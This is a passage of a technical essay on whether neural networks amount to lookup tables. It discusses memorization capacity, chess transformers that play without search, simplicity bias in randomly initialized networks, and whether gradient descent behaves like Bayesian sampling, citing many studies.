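| Model | Weights (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per weight | Capacity in bits per token |
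| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example from Morris and colleagues | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 0.002 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.08 | 5.03 | 4,670 | 0.0008 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9.0 | 22 | 2,440 | 0.0015 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 | 22 | 630 | 0.006 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 | 15.1 | 40 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 32 | 113 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 | 45 | 60 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 33 | 21 | 0.17 |

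Morris and colleagues wrote in 2025 that contemporary language models all had at least a hundred training tokens per parameter. Three of the models above have fewer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about ninety times as much capacity per token as the 8-billion-weight example. If each token took two bits to store and the model stored nothing else, it could hold nearly a tenth of its training text.

That estimate extrapolates the capacity figure well beyond the networks Morris and colleagues measured, which had at most 20 million weights. But stored size gives a similar limit. DeepSeek keeps most of V4-Pro's weights in a 4-bit format, which allows roughly 0.2 bits per token of training text. So the weights still can't hold all of the training text, though the margin has shrunk from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten.

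Repetition narrows the margin further, because a table needs only one copy of a repeated passage. Morris and colleagues started with a dataset that had already been deduplicated, but after they cut it into 64-token pieces, 1–2% of the pieces were identical, and they had to deduplicate it again. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the K2-Horizon models are synthetic, meaning that other programs wrote them, partly by rewriting existing text. DeepSeek filtered much model-written text out of the training data for V4.1-Flash because it considered such text "implicit duplication". Even if K2-Horizon's synthetic tokens contained nothing new, the 7B model's capacity per remaining token would less than double, and the model still couldn't hold all the remaining text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold all its text only if about eleven tokens in twelve were redundant, which seems unlikely but no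 longer absurd.

A limit on total memorization still leaves room for many individual passages. Twenty-nine billion bits can hold a lot of text, and models do reproduce passages from their training data. Morris and colleagues tested how often a model could complete a 64-token training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, it completed all of them. As the sets grew, the rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for sequences the model had never seen. They conclude that the remaining completions came from general knowledge of the language. This is consistent with the capacity limit, but they had removed all duplicates, so the result doesn't cover passages that appear many times in the training data.

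Some designers now build a table into the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) tests a component called Engram, which looks up the last two or three tokens in a large table and passes the result to the rest of the network. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $2\times10^{15}$ three-token sequences, too many to give each its own row. As *Memory Grafting* (2026) explains, Engram therefore uses hash functions to assign each sequence to a row, and the network's current internal state determines how much of the retrieved row to use. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 196 billion of the 748 billion weights belong to this table. So even if a size argument shows that a model isn't one big table of its training text, the model can still contain a table.

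### Chess without search

Chess makes a cleaner test, because the answers are well defined and there are far more positions than anyone could list. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from the website Lichess. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program, search through possible continuations to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They then sorted the estimates into 128 bins and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the bin directly.

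The network plays whichever move it rates highest, with no search, except that Stockfish chose among its top five moves when all five were rated almost certain to win. This was because the network tended to put off finishing won games. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the network can hold 972 million bits. The training set contains 15.3 billion estimates at $\log_2 128=7$ bits each, or 107 billion bits. This is 110 times the network's capacity and 12 times its stored size at 32 bits per weight. The estimates could be compressed to fewer than 7 bits each, since most legal moves are bad and the winning chances cluster near zero. But they would fit within the network's capacity only if they averaged 0.06 bits each, as predictable as a yes-or-no answer that is "no" more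 than 99% of the time.

But a player needs only one good move per board, not all those estimates. The training set has 528 million boards with about 30 legal moves each, so a table of best moves takes $528\text{ million}\times\log_2 30$, or about 2.6 billion bits. This is only 2.7 times the capacity and well below the stored size of 8.6 billion bits.

Even that margin disappears if the table is allowed to make mistakes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on best moves alone. On unseen boards from ordinary games, it chose the move Stockfish rated best 56.3% of the time. By the formula above, a table that did equally well on the training boards would need 1.8 bits per board, or 0.94 billion bits in total, which would just fit in the network.

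There are good reasons to doubt that training produced such a table. Ruoss and colleagues' network went through its data only 2.67 times, while the runs that produced the figure of 3.6 bits per weight went through theirs hundreds of times. Ruoss and colleagues also saw overfitting, in which a network improves on its training data while getting worse on new boards, only when the network had nearly enough capacity for a table. With 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more overfitted. Those games supply about 87 million bits of estimates, and the smallest of these networks can store 25 million. With 100,000 games, the data came to 840 million bits and the overfitting disappeared.

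The network could not store a table of every legal chess position. There are more than $10^{44}$ by the usual estimate, so even one bit for each would exceed the network's capacity by a factor of about $10^{35}$. Most of these positions are bizarre, and nobody has shown that the network plays well in them. But real games also soon reach positions that were not in the training set. Only 14.7% of the boards in a fresh sample of games had appeared in it, and most of those came from the first few moves.

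Later networks provide similar evidence. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela Chess Zero project, describes a network with 240 million weights that plays without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks of about this size play better than theirs with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) analyses another Leela network, BT4, which played five games without search against a human rated above 2100 and won them all.

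### What size adds to held-out testing

We can show that the chess network isn't a table of its training data without counting bits, by testing it on inputs that were not in the training set. Of the 10,000 puzzles, 133 began from a board in the training set. A pure table would have had no entry for the starting positions of the others, yet the network solved 95.4% of all the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorization on these grounds.

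Comparing sizes couldn't have replaced this test, because a table of the best moves for the test set would easily fit in the network. The moves for all 62,561 boards in the test games take only 307,000 bits, about a three-thousandth of what the network could store. The network can't have stored this table because it never saw the answers.

A system's size becomes useful when the tester can't be sure that the test questions were absent from its training data. Most developers don't publish their training data, and test questions often leak into it. The tester can instead draw inputs at random from a large domain after training has ended. If a table covers a fraction q of the domain and fails elsewhere, it passes n independent tests with probability $q^n$. A table that covers 99% of the domain would pass a thousand tests about four times in 100,000. So a system that passes them all very probably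 handles nearly the whole domain, and the tester can compare its size with that of a table covering the whole domain, not just the thousand inputs tried.

This method needs far fewer tests than Harwood's procedure, which counts only inputs that the tester has tried. Harwood's procedure would need about 200 million correct best moves to exceed the chess network's capacity. However, this method has a small chance of error and requires tests that nobody could have predicted.

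A table of the sums of all ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers would need $10^{20}$ rows (counting numbers with leading zeros). DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not store it, because its 1.6 trillion weights would occupy only $2.6\times10^{13}$ bits even at 16 bits each. If a model of that size correctly adds a thousand random pairs, it almost certainly has no table of the sums, whatever was in its training data. It might still have a table of single-digit sums, which needs only 200 rows (two digits, with or without a carry), and work through the columns one at a time, which most people would call an algorithm.

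### When one entry serves many inputs

Neither held-out tests nor size arguments can easily rule out a table whose entries each cover many similar inputs. The essay *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* defends a view of this kind. It holds that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks, and it predicts that a typical model will be far better at chess than at "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules. A table in this loose sense can pass any held-out test whose questions resemble the training data, and it doesn't need many rows to do so.

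Size does limit how much of the work the rows can do. If the chess network spent its entire capacity on best moves, it would have room for about 200 million of them. To cover $10^{44}$ positions, each row would have to serve more than $10^{35}$, and the network would need some way of sending every position to a suitable row. Nearly all the chess knowledge would then be in the sorting. If the network instead compared each new board with stored boards, it would have to keep the boards as well. An arbitrary legal position takes about 150 bits to specify, which leaves room for six million, or about one in eighty of those in the training set. (Boards from human games are more predictable and would take less.)

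Only tests on inputs unlike any in the network's training data can show how far the sorting extends. Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million boards from the training set. These boards had more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on boards like these and on some stranger ones, without forcing it to choose legal moves.

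| Boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules of movement carried over to new boards much better than the quality of play did. A program that copied the move from the most similar training board would presumably have made far more illegal moves on a board with fifteen knights. Some of the fall in the last column is misleading, because a player with three queens often has several winning moves and Stockfish ranks only one of them first. But on the boards full of knights, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues found a similar weakness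 in a smaller network with 9 million weights, whose rating fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960.

So the network seems to have learned something close to a general rule for how pieces move, while its choice of good moves depends much more on whether the kind of position is familiar. Counting bits would not have revealed this difference, because the network's size is the same in both cases.

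## Do most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions?

A network large enough to store a lookup table may still learn something simpler if training is more likely to find simple functions. Wentworth's point about free parameters implies that it is, because more weight settings compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. Researchers test this premise by setting the weights at random instead of training them.

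Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. Now draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero, and write

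$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta}\,[\,f_\theta=f\,]$$

for the chance that the network computes the function f, where θ stands for the whole list of weights and $f_\theta$ for the function they compute. Researchers call P(f) the prior, because it describes the network before any training.

The main test case uses functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have $2^7=128$ possible combinations, so we can write each function out in full as a string of 128 bits, one answer for each combination in a fixed order. There are $2^{128}$ such strings, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which has about 2,000 weights and can compute nearly all of these functions. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up about 64,000 bits, 500 times the length of the string that fully describes the function it computes. Its size therefore doesn't rule out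 any of these functions, so any preference for simple ones must have another source.

### Why probable functions have short descriptions

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives a general reason to expect such a preference. The argument applies to any fixed procedure that turns random inputs into outputs. For a network, the inputs are the weights and the outputs are the functions those weights compute.

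Imagine a program that goes through every setting of the weights, rounded to some number of digits, and works out which function each one computes. It then lists the functions with their probabilities. The program would take absurdly long to run, but its text is short. It can also give each function a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, just as the shortest lookup table gives short codewords to common entries. Anyone who has the program can now specify f by its codeword, so the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can't be much higher than the codeword's length:

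$$K(f)\le -\log_2 P(f)+c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c}.$$

The constant c covers the length of the program. Since nobody can calculate K(f), Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate $\tilde K(f)$ from a compression algorithm, and let two constants absorb the mismatch:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants a and b in this simplicity-bias bound depend on the network but not on the function. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions by the highest $\tilde K$ among them gives a rough value for a, and b is often near zero.

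Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to hold under five conditions. The map must be simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than a typical output's, because otherwise c would outweigh the other terms. It must have many more inputs than outputs, so that the outputs can differ in probability, and it must still have many outputs. It must be nonlinear. Finally, it must not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which have short programs but which a compression algorithm treats as random.

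One of their examples breaks the first condition. They took a 32 × 32 grid of randomly chosen +1s and −1s, multiplied it by random strings of 32 bits, and recorded only the sign of each resulting number. Over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones because the random grid determined which outputs were common. When they used a grid with a simple repeating pattern instead, the common outputs were simple.

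Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet the conditions, because describing the architecture is enough to specify the map, and the length of this description grows far more slowly with the number of inputs n than the $2^n$ bits of a typical function. That is true for large n, but with seven inputs a typical function takes only 128 bits, and it would be hard to describe a neural network in so few. The proof therefore gives almost no information about the test case, and only an experiment can show whether the bound holds there. The argument also doesn't explain why a network should be biased at all, since the bound would hold even if every function were equally probable.

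### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a version of the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods that make zip files. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into the shortest chunks that have not appeared before, so a repetitive string gives few chunks. They averaged the number of chunks over a forward and a backward reading, then multiplied by $\log_2 128=7$. A function that always gives the same answer scores 7 by definition. The alternating string 0101…, which represents the function that copies its last input, scores 21.

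They drew ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. In a uniform draw from the $2^{128}$ functions, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about one in $10^{19}$. The network repeated itself constantly. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{88.7\,r},$$

a formula with no constants to adjust. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1%.

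A sample of ten billion draws can't measure probabilities below one in ten billion, so it directly covers about eight orders of magnitude. Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the formula to all $2^{128}$ functions and estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This estimate is extrapolated from the most common functions, and no feasible experiment could check the smallest probabilities.

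In a sample of a hundred million random draws of the weights, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. It made little difference whether the weights came from a normal or uniform distribution, or from a narrow or wide one.

### A case with an exact answer

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the bias exists even in the simplest network, a perceptron with a single unit. The perceptron computes a weighted sum of its n binary inputs, with no bias term (an adjustable constant added to the sum), and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, then the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $2^n-1$.

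We can check this by hand for two binary inputs. Suppose the weights have sizes 3 and 1. The four possible input combinations are 00, 10, 01 and 11.

| Weights | Sums for 00, 10, 01, 11 | Inputs with output 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +3, +1 | 0, 3, 1, 4 | 3 |
| +3, −1 | 0, 3, −1, 2 | 2 |
| −3, +1 | 0, −3, 1, −2 | 1 |
| −3, −1 | 0, −3, −1, −4 | 0 |

Each choice of signs has probability 1/4 and gives a different count. With more inputs, the choices are still equally likely and still give different counts. To see why, let A be the set of inputs with negative weights, and let the total of any set of inputs be the sum of the sizes of its weights. Flipping the bits that belong to A in each input string turns the condition "the sum is above zero" into "the total of the inputs set to 1 is larger than A's total". The number of strings with output 1 therefore equals the number of sets with a larger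 total than A. Ties have probability zero when the weights come from a continuous distribution, so each choice of signs puts A at a different place in the ranking of totals and gives a different count.

With seven inputs, each count from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has a count of zero, so its probability is 1/128. A uniform draw from all functions would produce it with probability $2^{-128}$. Seven functions have a count of one, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions have counts near the middle, so their average probability is much lower.

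The contrast with $2^{-128}$ is partly due to the perceptron's limitations. By a standard count, it can compute at most about ten billion of the $2^{128}$ functions, and it can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. But the bias doesn't depend on these limitations. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for infinitely wide networks of ReLU units (which replace negative sums with zero), each extra layer strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions, which give the same answer to nearly every input.

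Lopsided functions are simple because a short list of exceptions describes them. A function that outputs 1 for only three arbitrary inputs out of 128 is a table with three rows. So a bias towards low complexity disfavours only long tables. Lopsidedness doesn't fully explain the bias, however. Among functions that output 1 for exactly half of the inputs, where a list of exceptions saves nothing, the orderly function 0101… was much more common than the average.

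### The number of complex functions

Even so, most settings of the weights do not compute simple functions. Any one simple function is much more probable than any one complex function, but there are many more complex ones. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of functions one can describe, so the number with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability.

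Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found this balance in a network with ten layers of 40 units. Across a hundred million random draws, the total probability was nearly flat across the levels of Lempel–Ziv complexity. The formula of Valle Pérez and colleagues implies the same balance. If we give the r-th most common function a codeword of about $\log_2 r$ bits, then a share k/128 of random networks compute functions with codewords of at most k bits. About 16% compute a function with a codeword of at most 20 bits, and half compute one whose codeword is longer than 64 bits. If we drew functions uniformly instead, one with a codeword of at most 20 bits would come up once in $2^{108}$ draws.

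A flat spread is enough to favour simple functions once there are data to fit. Suppose we draw random weights again and again until a network gets m training examples right. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs passes with probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so Mingard and colleagues approximate its chance of being the one we end up with, averaged over training sets, by

$$P(f\mid m\text{ examples})\;\propto\;P(f)\,(1-\varepsilon(f))^m .$$

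A function unrelated to the target is wrong half the time, so each example halves the chance that it still fits, while the target fits every example. If the target takes 20 bits to describe, its prior probability is about $2^{-20}$. After 30 examples, the unrelated functions that still fit have a total prior probability of only about $2^{-30}$, a thousandth of the target's. Functions that nearly match the target take more examples to rule out. Under a uniform prior, the target never gains this advantage over the other functions that fit. After 64 of the 128 examples, $2^{64}$ functions still fit, all equally likely, and predictions for the other 64 inputs are no better than guesses. Whether gradient descent behaves like repeated random drawing is a separate question.

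A small change in the exponent would break the cancellation. If P(f) fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability of functions of complexity K would grow as $2^{0.1K}$, and functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues deliberately upset the balance. Their units apply the tanh function, which squashes each sum into the range from −1 to 1, and they drew the weights from a bell curve with an adjustable standard deviation, $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is large enough, the network enters the chaotic regime, where each layer pulls similar inputs further apart and, after enough layers, their outputs are almost unrelated. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) worked out the extreme case in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same paper. With infinite depth, width and $\sigma_w$, every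 output is an independent coin toss, so the prior is uniform.

The flat spread came from networks with $\sigma_w=1$. At $\sigma_w=8$, by the 2025 paper's estimate, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that a random network was overwhelmingly likely to compute one of them. In ReLU networks, changing $\sigma_w$ hardly affects the prior, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number mostly just rescales the outputs.

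Mingard and colleagues also used the chaotic regime to test whether the prior affects learning. They trained both tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w=8$ made significantly more errors. It tended to learn functions more complex than the target, whereas the function the other network learned most often was simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both networks did badly. The two networks had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. But large initial weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the prior may not be the only cause.

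### Simple by which measure?

The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, objects that simplicity is always relative to a code. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives probable things short codewords, so every learning method prefers what is simple in *some* code. In Dingle and colleagues' argument, for example, functions that are probable under the network's prior have short codewords by construction. The experiments are informative only because these functions also tend to be simple by Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure that was not derived from the network.

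Mingard and colleagues suggested a link to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to sequences that shorter programs can produce. Sterkenburg grants that the match between the prior and a popular compression algorithm is interesting and possibly significant. But he doubts that treating this prior as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity is useful, or even meaningful. Even Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and for a string of 128 bits, switching languages can change the complexity by more than the complexity itself.

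Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured complexity by the length of a short logical formula for each function, and by how often changing one or two inputs changes the output. More complex functions were less probable on these measures too. So the result is not specific to Lempel–Ziv compression, but this does not answer Sterkenburg's broader point, because the measures can disagree.

The parity function, for example, outputs 1 when the number of 1s among its inputs is odd, and one line of code computes it. Yet changing any single input changes the output, so parity is as complex as a function can be when complexity is measured by sensitivity to single changes. A list of the input combinations that give the output 1 needs 64 entries, none of which can be merged. Mingard and colleagues report in the 2023 version that trained networks can do worse than chance on parity. This suggests that networks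 favour functions that give similar inputs the same output, rather than short programs of every kind. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training favours compressed policies requires a preference for short programs, and a search procedure could be a short program whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly.

The bound also sets only an upper limit on probability. Complex functions must be improbable, but simple functions can be improbable too, and Dingle and colleagues found many outputs far below the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) showed that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. For a network, this means that a simple function can be very rare only if the weights that compute it are themselves patterned. Random draws seldom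 produce patterned weights, so all such functions together have little probability. This helps us predict what a typical random network computes, but it is less useful for judging whether one particular simple function, such as a planning procedure, is likely to turn up, since that function could be one of the rare ones.

### Larger networks

Counting how often each function recurs cannot give P(f) when the inputs are photographs, because even 1,000 photographs in two classes allow $2^{1000}$ labelings. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a known result about infinitely wide networks. If the weights are random, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve (a Gaussian process), whose formula can be used to estimate the probability of a labeling. For ten images of handwritten digits, these estimates closely matched the frequencies found by sampling ten million random networks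 of ordinary width.

They then drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network's weights and looked at how each labeled 1,000 CIFAR10 photographs. The more probable labelings were simpler, meaning that a smaller share of inputs had a close neighbour with a different label. Mingard and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on 1,000 MNIST digits with 20,000 random ten-layer tanh networks. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 made complex labelings much more probable, as it had with seven inputs.

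These tests show that the same trend exists in larger networks but not how much the prior helps with real labels. We can estimate that from another result. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the error of networks trained on 10,000 images, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two. Their formula depends on P(U), the probability that a random network gives all 10,000 images the right label:

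$$-\ln(1-\text{error})\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1},$$

where m is the number of images and δ is the small chance that the bound fails. Working backwards from the published bounds gives P(U), and $-\log_2 P(U)$ is the number of bits it takes to specify the labels with the prior's help. Without any prior, 10,000 yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits.

| Dataset | Convolutional network, four layers | Fully connected network, one hidden layer |
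| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 2,100 bits | 2,700 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2,800 bits | 3,000 bits |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 9,600 bits | 10,500 bits |

The prior shortens the description of the MNIST labels by about three quarters. For CIFAR10, the convolutional prior shortens it by only about 4%, and the fully connected prior does slightly worse than no preference at all. Merging ten classes into two arbitrary groups probably makes the photographs harder to classify, and the estimates depend on the assumed spread of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller spread they had measured in trained networks, the error bounds rose above 50%, the error rate of guessing. Yet the trained convolutional network classified 68% of unseen CIFAR10 photographs correctly. Either these estimates understate how well the prior suits photographs, or training itself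 contributes much to the network's accuracy.

According to the 2023 version of Mingard and colleagues' paper, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time) with random weights also compute functions much less sensitive to changes in their inputs than functions drawn uniformly at random. But the networks again computed only yes-or-no functions. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that training introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights.

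## Does gradient descent prefer simple functions?

The bias of random networks is evidence about trained ones only if it survives training. Gradient descent might reach each function that fits the data about as often as random drawing would, so that trained networks follow the prior P(f). Or it might add its own preference for simple functions. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common version in which each step uses a small random batch of examples.

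### Training as random sampling

If we redraw random weights until a network fits every example in a training set S, each function f that fits comes up with probability

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior. Since P(S) is the same for every f, a function that was a thousand times as probable as another before we saw the data is still a thousand times as probable afterwards, provided both fit.

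Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this posterior with the functions that training finds. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images, and training stopped as soon as the network classified them all correctly. They identified each function by its classifications of 100 unseen digits, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained a million networks from different starting weights and drew a million samples from the posterior, using the Gaussian-process formula for infinitely wide networks.

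Both methods put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. A function's frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The random draws generalized slightly better, with an average error of 1.61%, against 1.88% for the trained networks.

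Some of this agreement follows from both methods being accurate. A classifier that gets each digit right 98% of the time, independently, labels all 100 correctly in about 13% of runs, so any two classifiers this good would often produce the same labeling out of the $10^{30}$ possible. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different digits were roughly independent. They also found that trained and random networks tended to get the same digits wrong, which is more informative.

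Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. But the match became much weaker when they randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels, so that the networks had to store exceptions as well as a rule. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent follows the prior only when the prior strongly favours a few of the functions that fit, and that with noisy labels it favours them less, so other influences on training have more effect.

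### Guess and check

The Gaussian-process formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so drawing random weights for an ordinary network is a more direct test. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) reports such a test, using a procedure called guess and check, which draws uniformly random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. This is feasible only for tiny training sets. If each draw amounted to a coin toss for every label, 32 examples would take about four billion draws.

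With few examples, guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. This supports the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't. If so, almost any method of finding a fit will probably find one that generalizes well, and gradient descent itself contributes little to generalization.

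Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of starting weights. They trained a small convolutional network on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and repeated this 2,000 times with each method. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD classified 83.6% of unseen digits correctly, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

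The change did not help guess and check, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU layer does not change the network's classifications. The scale matters for SGD because large weights give large outputs, so once the network classifies an example correctly, the loss on it is already close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Training then stops close to the first fit it reaches, which is much like a guess. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks they had found by guess and check. Almost all of these networks improved on unseen digits, even though they already fitted all the training data. So the networks that generalize best occupy only a small part of the volume that fits 16 examples, and SGD moves towards that part.

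Peleg and Hein then varied the architecture, with up to 32 training examples. Widening the network improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check, so the gain must come from SGD itself. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and expect this effect to change with more data.

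### More data

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. They used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At the same low training loss, typical weight settings generalized at least as well as those SGD found. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough, and the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), describes it as more pronounced in narrower networks. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width improves generalization with SGD but not with random drawing.

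Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very little data and Yang and colleagues generally more. They therefore studied the range between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Guess and check would take far too long here, so they instead estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. This number is finite because each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1.

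Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk. At each step it flips a few weights, measures the new accuracies A′ and Q′, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

using the current estimate of g. After every step it raises the estimate for the combination it is now in, which makes a return there less likely. The walk is thus driven out of common combinations and into rare ones. Once it visits all of them about equally often, the estimates are approximately right, up to a constant factor. Some runs took three weeks.

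The table gives test accuracies for the smallest of the three networks. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

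On MNIST the gap shrank from 30 points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27 to 9. Pakman and colleagues compared three architectures on two datasets with two versions of gradient descent. In all twelve comparisons the gap was smaller with 300 images than with 30, although in four of them it grew slightly between 300 and 600. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce and that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data.

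This probably explains part of the disagreement, but the case is weaker than the shrinking gap suggests. Gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison, by 5 to 14 points with 600 images, and gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST, random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The earlier studies also differed in ways other than the amount of data. Peleg and Hein tested only two-class problems, while Yang and colleagues included regression too. Yang and colleagues also compared networks at equal training loss, whereas Peleg and Hein let SGD continue to a lower loss than guess and check could reach, which may explain much of SGD's advantage.

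All of these networks are small, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* describes the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep ones. Gradient descent also sometimes does worse than drawing weights at random. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, when a network generalizes only long after fitting its data, gradient descent can get trapped at weights that fit the data without generalizing.

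### How averaging favours shared patterns

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) offers an explanation of why gradient descent itself would have a bias. Each step follows the average of the gradients for the individual examples. Gradients that point the same way add up, while the average is small in every direction if each example's gradient points a different way. So the weights that change fastest are the ones that help with many examples at once.

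They illustrate this with a model with six weights, each multiplied by a different input feature. There are four training examples and one held-out example, all with targets of 1 or −1. Each example has one feature of its own, and all five share the sixth. Both of an example's features have the same sign as its target.

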